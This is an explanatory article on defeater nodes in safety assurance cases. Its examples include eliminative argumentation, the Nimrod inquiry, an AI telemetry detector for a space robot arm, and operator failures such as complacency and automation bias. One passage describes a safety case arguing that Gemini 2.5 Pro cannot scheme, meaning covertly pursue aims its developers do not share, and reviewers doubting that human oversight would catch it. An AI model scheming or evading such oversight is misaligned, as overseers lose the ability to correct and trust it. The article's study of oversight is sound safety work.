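# Defeater nodes for human-factor risks in safety assurance cases

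## What is an assurance case, and what does a defeater add to it?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a property such as acceptable safety. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case. A defeater is a node in the argument that records a reason to doubt one of its parts. Many defeaters concern hardware or software; for example, a sensor may drift, or a test may have missed a fault. A human-factor defeater concerns how people perceive, trust, use or respond to the system. For example, an operator may stop checking because an automated monitor has raised no alerts, or may dismiss a correct alert. Either mistake can remove much of the monitor's benefit.

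*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) traces modern safety case diagrams to Tim Kelly and to Bishop and Bloomfield, who developed them in parallel in the late 1990s after a series of disasters. One was the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 workers. Canada and the United Kingdom now require a safety case to run a nuclear facility, and carmakers must prepare one to comply with ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Some industries still write the case as a long narrative report, but the work on defeaters mostly assumes a diagram of boxes and arrows.

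### Claims, steps and evidence

*Eliminative Induction* (2013), by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the example of a medical device whose users type its settings on a keypad. Its diagram starts from the claim that the designers have dealt with the entry errors the keypad could cause. A claim is a true-or-false statement that needs support. Three narrower claims support this one: users are unlikely to press several keys at once, the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and a single press seldom registers twice. The argument step from these claims to the top one depends on a rule, usually unwritten in safety cases, that if the designers have dealt with every design error they identified, they have dealt with all keypad errors. The evidence is at the bottom of the diagram. For the markings, it consists of a design review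 that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that show no user errors.

Any competent reviewer could raise doubts about this fragment, even though it looks complete. The people who reviewed the keypad may have looked at an older version. The logs may come from too few trials, or from unusual users or conditions. There may be a fourth design error that nobody thought of. A diagram that shows only supporting claims and evidence has nowhere to record these doubts.

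Safety arguments can have the same gap. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case in 2004 and 2005 had missed this danger. The inquiry found, in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), that the organisations involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for thirty years, and believed they were "merely documenting something which they already knew". *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) quotes this finding as a textbook example of confirmation bias, the habit of accepting whatever agrees with what one already believes.

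Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, later described the failures in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He said the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's whole safety case to the manufacturers. Nobody who operated or maintained the aircraft at its base took part, and very few of them knew the document existed. It left 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, without proper closure or mitigation. He complained that military safety cases in general argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined why hazards might make it unsafe, and he wanted to rename them "risk cases".

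The 40 per cent figure shows that many risks were recorded as open despite confirmation bias. The responsible people still signed the case off, during a slide presentation. A defeater is meant to make such doubts harder to overlook than they would be in a separate list. It is attached to the part of the argument it threatens, so anyone who wants to accept the conclusion should have to deal with it first. However, adding nodes does not in itself improve a case. Haddon-Cave had also seen safety diagrams that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

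### From Toulmin's rebuttals to eliminative argumentation

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) traces the idea of building exceptions into an argument to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who held in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that formal logic poorly describes how people reason in practice. In his account, a speaker defends a claim with data and, if pressed, with a warrant, the general rule that justifies the step from the data to the claim. In one of his examples, the claim is that Harry is a British citizen, the data is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are British citizens. Because this rule is only generally true, a careful speaker adds a qualifier such as "presumably" and allows for rebuttals, the circumstances in which the claim would fail.

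John Pollock, another philosopher, developed the point into a theory of defeasible reasoning, which gives good grounds for a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Its form is "if E, then usually C, unless R, S, T and so on". The "and so on" is essential because nobody has the complete list of exceptions. Pollock called the exceptions defeaters and distinguished two kinds, rebutting and undercutting. Henry Prakken, who works on formal models of argument, called attention to a third, the undermining defeater.

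The argument that Harry is British because he was born in Bermuda can face all three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater, such as Harry having renounced his citizenship, attacks the claim that he is British. An undermining defeater, such as Harry having been born in London, attacks the evidence that he was born in Bermuda. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. For example, if both of Harry's parents were foreigners with no settled status in Bermuda when he was born, his birthplace doesn't show that he is British, though he could have obtained citizenship later by living in the United Kingdom. Goodenough and colleagues admit that the difference between rebutting and undercutting is subtle, and they distinguish the two by asking what follows if the defeater is true. A true rebutting defeater makes the claim false, whereas a true undercutting defeater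 leaves the claim without adequate justification, though the claim may still be true.

The 2013 paper combines Pollock's defeaters with a much older idea. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed that investigators establish a theory by ruling out the reasons why it might be false, and in the twentieth century L. Jonathan Cohen built a kind of probability on this principle. If people have identified *n* reasons to doubt a claim and have eliminated *i* of them, the Baconian probability of the claim is "*i* out of *n*", which the paper writes as *i*|*n*. This is not a fraction, so two out of four, which leaves two doubts, differs from one out of two, which leaves one. Zero out of four means that nobody has yet eliminated a doubt, not that the claim is false.

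In the keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues draw eight defeaters under the claim that the markings are unambiguous. Two are general doubts that the others refine, so only six count. Four of these have been answered, so confidence in the claim is 4|6. The remaining two are that the trial users were atypical and that the conditions of use were atypical. Both concern people and how they use the device, and neither was apparent from the original diagram. The count is crude because a trivial doubt weighs as much as a serious one. Its inventors seem to have seen this, since they write that the denominator is not so interesting and that what matters is which doubts are left and whether they deserve more effort.

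By 2015 the three researchers had a full method, which they called eliminative argumentation. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, presents it using a software example with all three kinds of defeater. The claim is that a system is acceptably reliable, and the evidence is an automated analysis of its code that found no errors. The code may contain errors of a kind the analysis can detect, which would rebut the claim. The analysis may have missed some errors, perhaps because someone used the tool incorrectly, which would undermine the evidence. The system may also have errors that no code analysis can reveal, which would undercut the inference. Goodenough's examples of these include timing errors, wrong requirements and an error-prone user interface. Many human-factor doubts resemble the user interface example, in that the technical evidence is sound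 but the system still fails when someone uses it.

He also allows for counter-evidence, which is evidence that contradicts a claim. Engineers who find it can repair the system, restrict the claim (for instance, by forbidding use under certain conditions), show that the counter-evidence is wrong, or accept it and have less confidence in the claim.

### A forecast with its doubts marked

Diemert and colleagues use a weather forecast to show what a finished eliminative argument looks like. The top claim is that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. One defeater is that there may be too little moisture, and another is that the temperature may not drop far enough. Diemert and colleagues answer the temperature defeater with one item of evidence, raise no further doubt, and close the branch with the mark "OK", meaning accepted.

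The doubt about moisture takes longer to address. A storm over the Pacific near Vancouver would supply the moisture, so a claim about the storm is placed under the defeater as an answer. Two new defeaters rebut that claim, because the wind may change direction and the storm may never reach the city. An item of evidence answers each of them, but each item has its own undermining defeater, to which the authors offer no reply. These two branches end in "Res", for residual. An inference rule connects the doubts about moisture and temperature to the claim about snow. Another defeater undercuts the rule by suggesting that it is unsound, and the authors present evidence to resolve that defeater.

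The marks record a judgement at the end of each branch, but they do not combine into a verdict on the forecast, so the reader still has to decide whether to plan for snow. They do show that the remaining doubts all concern the storm, not the temperature. Diemert and colleagues regard some residual doubt as almost unavoidable in real systems, and they say that how to formally combine different degrees of confidence is still being researched.

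The Vancouver diagram has no undeveloped node, marked "UND", but a related example in which Diemert argues that it will snow in Victoria does. Historical temperature records support the prediction of a freeze there, but two claims about the records, that they are trustworthy and that they are relevant to the forecast, still have no argument beneath them. "UND" means that somebody has work to do, whereas authors use "Res" when they have stopped and are declaring the remaining doubt. Confusing the two marks means treating unfinished work as an accepted risk, which is roughly how the Nimrod's open hazards came to be accepted. In Diemert's version of the notation, every line of reasoning must end in a mark of some kind, or the structure is invalid.

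Another mark, "UNA", stands for evidence that is not yet available. Diemert and colleagues attach it to a formal proof that a sorting routine has no defects. Code inspection and unit test results are already available, and on their own they justify moderate confidence. The proof would raise that confidence to high.

### Three ways of drawing a doubt

In the keypad diagram, defeaters are red octagons. The text of a rebutting or undercutting defeater begins with "Unless" and that of an undermining defeater with "But", so a reader can tell from the first word whether the defeater attacks the evidence. Inference rules have their own green boxes, so an undercutting defeater can point to the rule it challenges. On this view, a successful test adds no support until someone has named the doubt it removes. The original method did not allow one claim to support another directly, but Diemert and colleagues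 dropped that restriction because engineers find it useful to break up a complicated claim.

In Assurance 2.0, the method of Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the positive argument is primary and defeaters serve more as a critique of it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) draws claims as blue ovals and defeaters as red ones, and recommends placing a defeater to the side of its target, which can be any node, including another defeater. A defeater can begin as vaguely as "I think there's something missing here", and the paper calls it a doubt as long as it has no argument beneath it. Someone then investigates and builds a small argument beneath it that either confirms or refutes the doubt.

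Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. The positive argument is that the light works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all in order, with a side claim that nothing else needs checking. A defeater challenges the side claim on the grounds that the light may work now but fail soon. Investigation shows that this doubt is justified, so they extend the main argument to cover future failure. The defeater can stay in the diagram as a comment for later readers who have the same doubt. They also provide an "exact" defeater, which is the negation of the claim it points to. With it they can reproduce an eliminative argument within their own method, by asserting that the light is faulty and then refuting every way it could be.

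Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the diagram style that Kelly introduced, has a dialectic extension for the same purpose. As Bloomfield and colleagues describe it, the extension represents a challenge with a special kind of link, which runs from the challenging argument to a node or another link. A large X marks a goal or link that the challenge has refuted. Diemert borrows the X for eliminative diagrams, where it crosses out a defeater that a counter-argument has resolved. Whether an X is good or bad for the system therefore depends on what it crosses out.

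The notations differ more in their rules than in their shapes. GSN lets experts judge how much of the case a successful challenge undermines. Assurance 2.0 has fixed rules for this, and it counts a case as closed only once someone has refuted each defeater or explicitly accepted it as a residual risk. This matters for doubts about people, which a single test can seldom eliminate.

### What a detector can get right and wrong

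A detector is an automated component that raises an alert when it finds an anomaly, a threat or a sign of disease. Each time, what it is looking for is either present or absent, and it either raises an alert or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Anomaly present | No anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | True positive (a true detection) | False positive (a false alarm) |
| **Silence** | False negative (a miss) | True negative |

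Engineers summarise a detector's performance with its recall and specificity. Recall is the share of real anomalies for which the detector raises an alert (true positives / (true positives + false negatives)). Specificity is the share of normal occasions on which it raises no alert (true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)).

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 stretches of telemetry, the stream of measurements a remote machine sends back to its operators, and 20 of them contain a real anomaly. With a recall of 90 per cent, it raises an alert for 18 of the 20 and misses 2. With a specificity of 95 per cent, it raises no alert for 931 of the 980 normal stretches and a false alarm for the other 49. The operator therefore receives 67 alerts, of which only 18, or about 27 per cent, are real. Of the 933 stretches without an alert, all but 2 are normal. This experience gives the operator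 some reason to discount alerts and a very good reason to trust their absence, but the detector's recall and specificity would not reveal either habit.

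## How does one real safety case set the operator beside an AI detector?

MDA Space, a Canadian company that builds robot arms for spacecraft, has worked with the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs on an AI detector that monitors telemetry from an arm used in human spaceflight. *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) presents the study in slides for a European Space Agency conference that September. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025), a paper from that December, covers its safety argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club scheduled a talk on it for its York symposium in February 2026. The companies were building the safety case while the detector was still in development, and they included the operators in the same argument as the software.

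### Three kinds of monitoring and one display

The arm sends telemetry to the ground, where operators look for readings that suggest a failure. They already use software that applies fixed if-then rules, and they also review the data themselves. Engineers find it hard to write rules for complex anomalies, and operators can miss subtle ones, especially when the work is demanding. An AI model trained on earlier data works quickly, does not tire and could recognise complex patterns. But Gasperski and colleagues ask how to certify such a system, whether to trust it with the task, and whether using it would affect the operators' own capability.

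The AI would run alongside the two existing methods, rule-based checks and manual review, and one display would show the results of all three. The operators would use the display to decide what to do next, the arm would perform the manoeuvre, and new telemetry would come down. The diagram of this loop shows manual review as a separate channel from the AI. But if the reviewers also see the AI's results, their review is separate only to the extent that they are willing to keep looking when the AI has found nothing.

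The project's guiding principle is that adding the AI should reduce safety risk relative to the same system without it. A detector that misses some anomalies can still meet this standard if it catches others that the rules and the operators would have missed. But the comparison is between whole systems, so any change in how the operators work counts too. If they review the data less carefully once the AI is there, the benefit can disappear even if the detector works exactly as designed.

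The companies needed their own argument because the usual route to certification does not suit machine learning. NASA and the European space agencies have standards for safety-related software, but these do not account for it. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, a companion talk from Critical Systems Labs, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers of conventional software write down what it must do and then check the design and code against those requirements. With machine learning, an algorithm generates the model from training data, so confidence depends heavily on testing. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, gives principles for a project-specific assurance argument, on the grounds that detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk are not yet possible. MDA and Critical Systems Labs borrowed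 this approach from the car industry.

### The argument from the top

The paper has three aims: to develop the safety case, to review research on how people work with AI monitors, and to find ways to validate the model. The review's findings are used in the safety case as doubts about operators, and the validation results are used as evidence about the detector. This is a paraphrase of the main structure:

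- AI-based telemetry monitoring is acceptably safe.
  - **Bounded actions:** there are limits on what the AI can do.
  - **Net reduction in safety risk:** the system is safer with the AI than without it.
    - An anomaly is present.
      - The AI raises an alert (true positive).
      - The AI raises no alert (false negative).
    - No anomaly is present.

The data flow suggests what could support the branch on bounded actions. The AI contributes to a display and does not command the arm, so a wrong output cannot by itself cause a wrong movement. It can cause harm only through what the operators do, or fail to do, after looking at the display. This limits the AI but shifts the remaining risk to the operators. A safety case that argued only that a human makes the final decision would give no reason to think that the human will decide well.

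The branch on net risk addresses that question. Its cases correspond to the four possible outcomes of any detector, so a reviewer can't object that one is missing at this level, as they might with the list of keypad errors.

The operators' role differs in each case. When the AI correctly raises an alert, risk falls only if the operators notice the alert, believe it and act in time. When the AI misses an anomaly, the system is no less safe than it was without the AI only if the rules and the operators still catch what they would have caught then. When there is no anomaly, silence does no immediate harm, but a false alarm distracts the operators and may lead them to interrupt a manoeuvre that was going well.

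Gasperski and colleagues introduce a sample of human-factor defeaters directly after the division into true positives and false negatives. Casey and colleagues quote one that applies to the true positives: "unless the operator becomes de-sensitized to AI/ML generated reports of anomalies" because so many reports are false. If that happens, a correct alert may not lower the risk. Both works also name complacency, in which operators trust the AI to monitor safety for them. This applies most directly to the false negatives, because a complacent operator is no longer an independent check on what the AI has missed.

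Both doubts concern effects that carry over from one case to another. False alarms happen only when no anomaly is present, but the desensitisation they cause is harmful later, when an anomaly is present and the alert is correct. Similarly, complacency grows during long periods in which the AI is right and becomes harmful when the AI is wrong. Dividing the argument into cases treats each stretch of telemetry as a fresh event, but operators remember the earlier ones. Without the defeaters, a reader could check each case separately, find it satisfactory, and miss that performance in one case affects the operators' behaviour in another.

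The answers to these doubts were far from complete in September 2025. The evidence in the human-factors part of the diagram includes a training manual, which on its own can show what operators were told but not what they do. Another defeater ends in a node marked "Undeveloped", and Gasperski and colleagues explain that the argument against it is still in progress. The safety case had therefore not yet established that the AI would reduce risk overall, although the diagram did show where the argument was incomplete.

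Casey and colleagues regard this early, incomplete state as a strength. Engineers often write a safety argument at the end, to document what they have already done, but here the argument has driven the evaluation during development. The desensitisation defeater, for example, sets the false-alarm rate apart from other performance figures by requiring the test team to measure it and the human-factors specialists to interpret it. Casey and colleagues call defeaters "an effective means of guiding systematic evaluation", but they were judging their own project and had no similar project without defeaters for comparison.

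### What the tests of the detector found

The technical side of the argument relies on two kinds of test, and Gasperski and colleagues label the results of both as preliminary.

Metamorphic testing helps when nobody can specify the right output for every possible input. The tester starts with an input that the model handles correctly, changes it in a known way, and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as engineers expect. Each such expectation is a metamorphic relation. The study's fifteen relations act as a kind of functional requirement for a model that otherwise has none. In one relation, the tester takes an event that the model has correctly classed as normal and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to one measurement, which Gasperski and colleagues call Input A. The model should now report an anomaly. If the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25, the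 model should still class the event as normal.

Gasperski and colleagues list results for five relations. In each, the highest-quality models failed 30 of 150 tests, or one in five. Four of the relations start with a normal event and make a change that ought not to matter:

- shifting the record by one second;
- shifting the values of Input B by 0.1 units;
- adding slight noise to Input A;
- adding slight noise to Input B.

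A failure on any of these four relations is a false alarm. The remaining relation adds 5 per cent random outliers to data that contain few outliers. The model should then detect an anomaly, so a failure here is a miss.

Most of the listed failures therefore concern the kind of error that could desensitise operators. These failures do not give a false-alarm rate for real operations, because engineers chose the disturbances and nobody has reported how often they occur in flight. The identical count for all five relations is odd and may have a common cause, such as one model in the group failing every time, but Gasperski and colleagues do not explain it. A failed test also does not always mean that the model is at fault, since the engineers' expectation could be wrong. Gasperski and colleagues conclude, with suitable modesty, that the relations can reveal where a model's behaviour differs from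 what an engineer expects.

Combinatorial testing addresses a different problem, that nobody can test every combination of operating conditions. The tester instead chooses a set of cases that includes every combination of values for any *t* conditions. Three conditions that can each be 0 or 1 have eight possible combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values (*t* = 2): 001, 010, 111 and 100. In conventional software, tests with *t* of up to 6 find about 99 per cent of defects. Researchers were still investigating whether the method can also tell good machine-learning models from poor ones. The first results are averages across high-quality models and cover part of the operating domain.

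| *t* | Test cases | Passed | Sensitivity (recall) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 (100%) | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 441 | 421.5 (95.6%) | 95.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 1,384 | 1,334.9 (96.5%) | 96.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 3,970 | 3,834.4 (96.6%) | 96.7% | 50.0% |

Gasperski and colleagues observe that higher values of *t* begin to expose weaknesses in the models. The models passed all 21 of the simplest tests, but at *t* = 4 they missed more than 3 per cent of the anomalies, or about 130 on average.

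The alarming specificity figures seem to rest on very few normal cases. At *t* = 1 the models passed every test and yet have a specificity of zero, which makes sense only if none of the 21 cases was normal. At *t* = 4 the overall pass rate is almost the same as the sensitivity. If the models failed half of the normal cases, even thirty such cases among the 3,970 would have lowered the pass rate to about 96.3 per cent, so there must have been about fifteen at most. The tests therefore provide a fair amount of information about misses but almost none about false alarms.

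The project's stated technical aim is high recall with few false positives, but the combinatorial results so far address only recall. Answering the desensitisation defeater requires a figure for false positives. High recall does not resolve the doubt about complacency either, because operators have more reason to stop looking for themselves when the detector rarely misses anything.

The slides also don't report how many anomalies the rules and the operators catch today. The guiding principle compares the system with and without the AI, so nobody can show a net reduction in risk without that baseline. Gasperski and colleagues also expect the work to help MDA handle more data, which would benefit the company but could weaken the safety case. If each operator has more telemetry to cover, manual review will probably become less thorough, and manual review helps protect the arm when the AI misses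 something.

### One argument or a separate report about people?

MDA could have left all this to a human-factors report. It has used outside specialists before. MDA's *Understanding the Human Factors in Advanced Space Robotics* (2023) announced that Human Factors North, a firm of seven consultants, would support such work on Canadarm3, a robot arm for a planned station near the Moon, including its ground control. Separate work of this kind makes sense because specialists know how to study workload, displays and fatigue, and few software engineers do. A long report also has more room than a box in a diagram to describe an experiment properly. If every finding became a node, the diagram would soon reach the length that Haddon-Cave complained about.

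The people who decide whether a system is safe may never use a separate human factors report. The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 16* warns that human factors work is ineffective as an afterthought. Such a report can also go out of date without anybody noticing. Suppose specialists test operators with a detector that raises two false alarms a day, and the software team later makes the detector more sensitive to improve its recall, so that it raises ten. The specialists' finding was correct, but it no longer applies. A single argument connects the false-alarm rate and the operators' response to the same defeater, so whoever changes one has a reason to recheck the other.

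Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes a sensible middle way on where to put human-factors evidence. *Human Factors Integration (HFI)* (2023), its guide for inspectors, lets operators of nuclear sites put the evidence in stand-alone documents or in the engineering and safety documents, as long as the amount is proportionate to the risk. Qualified specialists should write and review any formal stand-alone document. In either case, inspectors should look for a feedback loop that carries the findings back into the design and the safety case.

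Many projects keep a register of human-factors issues and assumptions. ONR also warns against letting project managers alone close the entries, because the significance of an issue may be lost. If a team closes an issue without fully resolving it, the assessment of any safety claim that depends on people should account for the remaining shortfall. If an assumption turns out to be wrong, the team must reassess the analyses that relied on it. Defeaters can serve as such a register within the argument.

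This connection is most needed where the argument treats human oversight as a safeguard in its own right. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe that human oversight has so far been assumed to be a central way of reducing risk in partial automation, which has often been built around it. They propose a single argument covering ethics, the wider system and the AI model, and place over-reliance and under-reliance on AI in the system part. They warn that anything that weakens people's ability to oversee the AI may undermine confidence in the whole safety case. One of their examples, which testing the model would not reveal, is an organisation whose staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI.

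Another of their examples shows how easily safety requirements can leave out the human response. A satellite detects wildfires and alerts a ground station, and one hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. The safety requirements are that the service locates a fire to within 200 metres, informs the emergency services within three hours, and identifies 95 per cent of the active fires that the satellite records in the area. A further requirement keeps false alarms at or below the rate of an existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. All four requirements concern the alert, and none covers what the fire crews do once they have it, even though the hazard is that the emergency services, rather than the satellite, miss the fire.

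A recent safety case for a much more general AI system has a similar weakness. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers do not share. One premise was that people under the company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers judged this premise closer to "an intuitive analogy" than to a claim with substantial evidence. They pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying erroneous code. Neither accident required stealth, because ordinary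 controls failed to stop a bad change.

The reviewers also built a counter-argument that the safety case relied on human oversight without justification. They argued that Google DeepMind had not specified the oversight in enough detail, and that the people doing it could be subject to automation bias (the tendency to accept what a machine reports), alert fatigue and time pressure. MDA and Critical Systems Labs, by contrast, included doubts of this kind in their own argument. Their answers were incomplete, but a reviewer could see which doubts to examine.

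A reasonable objection to using only defeaters here is that they describe people as things that can go wrong. Inge, Potiron and colleagues (2025) argue in *Integration of Human Factors into Complex System Safety* that designers should consider people as part of the system's architecture and "not just as potential causes of failures". In the telemetry system, operators may also catch an anomaly that both the rules and the AI have missed. That ability deserves a positive claim with its own evidence, and the defeaters about complacency can then challenge that claim.

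The best arrangement is therefore a single argument that draws on separate specialist studies. For example, specialists might write a hundred-page report on a simulator study of how operators respond to the telemetry display. The argument needs to include only the study's main result and the conditions under which it holds, attached to the defeater the study was meant to address.

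## Which human failures should the argument look for?

Gasperski and colleagues presented desensitisation and complacency as examples, so a safety case for the telemetry detector needs a way to find the other human failures. One way is to ask, for each of the detector's four outcomes, what the operator must do to keep the arm safe and how the operator could fail to do it.

| Outcome | What the operator needs to do | How the operator can fail |
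|---|---|---|
| True positive | Notice the alert, believe it and act in time | Dismisses the alert, misunderstands it or acts too late |
| False negative | Find the anomaly without the detector | Has stopped checking, or sees the signs and trusts the silence anyway |
| False positive | Recognise that the alert is false | Takes a harmful action, or responds more weakly to later alerts |
| True negative | Stay attentive and in practice | Slowly loses attention and skill |

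Dismissing a correct alert is the most obvious failure, but an operator can also respond at once and still not do enough. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, presented the board's analysis in her testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). About 20 seconds before the collision, an automatic conflict alert sounded in the control tower. Within two seconds, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key at that moment, blocking most of the instruction. The crew replied that they could see the airliner, and the controller turned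 to another aircraft.

The Washington Examiner (2026) reported that investigators concluded the controller should have issued a formal safety alert. The conflict alert he received was one of nearly half a dozen that evening, according to The Washington Times (2026), so desensitisation may have contributed. But he put a quick question to the crew, which suggests he didn't simply dismiss the alert, and he recalled spotting the conflict himself while scanning. An argument that covered only the risk of controllers ignoring alerts would have missed this failure.

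False positives can do harm immediately. During the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system classified two friendly aircraft as threats. Its operators acted on the classification, and three aircrew died (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*).

False alarms also do slower harm by weakening responses to later alarms, and this can affect a whole organisation. The Washington Metro uses track circuits to detect whether a train occupies a stretch of line. In 2009 the circuits were producing about 8,000 false alarms a week, as IEEE Spectrum reported in *US safety board determines DC metro crash was failure of both track circuits and safety culture*. Managers gave the faults low priority, and drivers saw odd signals so often that they did not report them. One circuit wrongly indicated an empty track for five days, until a train hit another that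 had stopped there.

True negatives, where the detector correctly raises no alarm, can still contribute to human failure. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) repeats Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that automation leaves people to do the monitoring, which is what they do worst. Jovchevski and colleagues add deskilling, the loss of abilities that people no longer use. An operator who has not found an anomaly by hand for a year may look carefully at the telemetry and still not recognise one. Incident records are unlikely to reveal this, because quiet periods produce no incidents.

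### Trusting alerts and trusting silence

Researchers have several overlapping names for these failures. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished compliance with a warning system, which means acting on an alert, from reliance on it, which means not taking precautions as long as there is no alert. The Patriot operators showed compliance, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* showed reliance. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground (Lee and See, *Trust in Automation*, 2004).

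A sensible operator complies with alerts to the extent that they are usually real, and relies on silence to the extent that it usually means all is well. In the earlier telemetry example, most alerts were false but silence was almost always correct. An operator could therefore have low compliance and high reliance, and a single question about whether operators "trust the detector" would reveal neither. Experimenters have found that false alarms can lower reliance as well as compliance, so the two are not fully independent. Over-reliance is broader than too much reliance in Meyer's sense, because it also covers accepting a false alert without checking it.

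Complacency and automation bias are harder to separate. Complacency is a lapse in monitoring, in which people notice fewer of a system's malfunctions than they would if doing the task by hand. Automation bias appears in decisions as errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt, and errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong prompt, in both cases despite contrary evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on both and concludes that they overlap, with attention central to each.

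Jovchevski and colleagues describe a pilot who lets an aircraft drift from its planned altitude because the autopilot has raised no alert, although the altimeter shows the discrepancy. The pilot became complacent when they stopped comparing the altimeter with the plan, and would have been just as complacent if the aircraft had stayed level. The error of omission occurred only when the aircraft drifted. A safety team that counts errors will therefore find complacency late, if at all.

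Jovchevski and colleagues also divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people follow the system's prompt or its silence without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they consult the evidence and follow the system anyway. Suppose software classes a nodule in a patient's lung as benign. A radiologist who sends the patient home without studying the scan shows weak bias. In Jovchevski and colleagues' example of strong bias, the radiologist sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges, knows the patient has smoked heavily, and judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but still sends the patient home because the software seems the better authority.

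Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however confident the user feels. This is their answer to the objection that deferring to a good system is rational for someone unsure of their own judgement. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers, but accepts its verdict on an applicant with irregular gig income. Their answer is convincing in this case because the officer knows of a specific weakness. It is less convincing for the pathology experiment they cite, because some of the experts may have had reasonable grounds to defer. Experts in that experiment abandoned their own estimate for the AI's 67 times, and the result was worse in 38 cases and better in 29.

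The distinction is useful to a safety team in any case, because the two forms need different remedies. Making operators open the raw telemetry before a manoeuvre could reduce weak bias, but it would do little for an operator who already looks at the data but believes the detector instead.

Misuse and disuse describe what people do with a system as a whole. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse, which false alarms commonly cause. Lee and See treat the *Royal Majesty* as a case of misuse. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley call it "abuse" when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how this will affect the people who remain, and they warn that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

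### Two loops and the exchanges between them

Listing failures by outcome shows where operators can fail but gives little idea of the cause. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to look for causes while the system is still being designed. ("Left shifting" means moving an activity earlier in a project.) They model the human and the machine as each repeating a loop of four activities: observe, orient, decide and act. To orient is to make sense of what one has observed. The two loops can run at very different speeds, and they are linked wherever one side passes information to the other. LaMonica and colleagues had drawn such linked loops for military command and control in 2022, and Larwood and colleagues turn the drawing into a search with five steps:

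1. Draw the activity as a diagram with a separate lane for each participant.
2. Mark every arrow that crosses between the human and the machine. Each is an exchange, and it ends with the receiver observing something.
3. Check each exchange against a general list of possible failures.
4. Reword the failures that apply so that they fit the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

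The general list has two parts. One asks whether the human intends to use the machine's output as the designer intended, and sorts the answers into use, misuse, abuse and disuse. Misuse is wider here than in Parasuraman and Riley, since it can include any use outside the intended one. The other part concerns the machine's behaviour:

- **Accuracy:** how often its responses are acceptable.
- **Bias:** whether its unacceptable responses follow a pattern.
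- **Variability:** whether the same input always gets the same response.
- **Stability:** how much the output changes after a small change in the input.
- **Uncertainty:** how it handles and reports degrees of confidence.
- **Robustness:** whether its performance declines gently near the edge of the conditions it was designed for.

Larwood and colleagues try the method on an imaginary airport where an AI system helps air traffic controllers schedule the runway. An aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing. The AI and the controller each assess the traffic and work out where to insert the aircraft in the landing sequence. The AI then displays its recommendation, and the controller chooses between it and their own plan.

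The display of the recommendation is one exchange, running from the machine's "decide" to the human's "observe". The general list of possible failures includes output that is unstable or hard to understand in the time available. At this airport, there are three corresponding failures: the recommended sequence keeps changing, the controller cannot understand it, or the controller takes too long to understand it.

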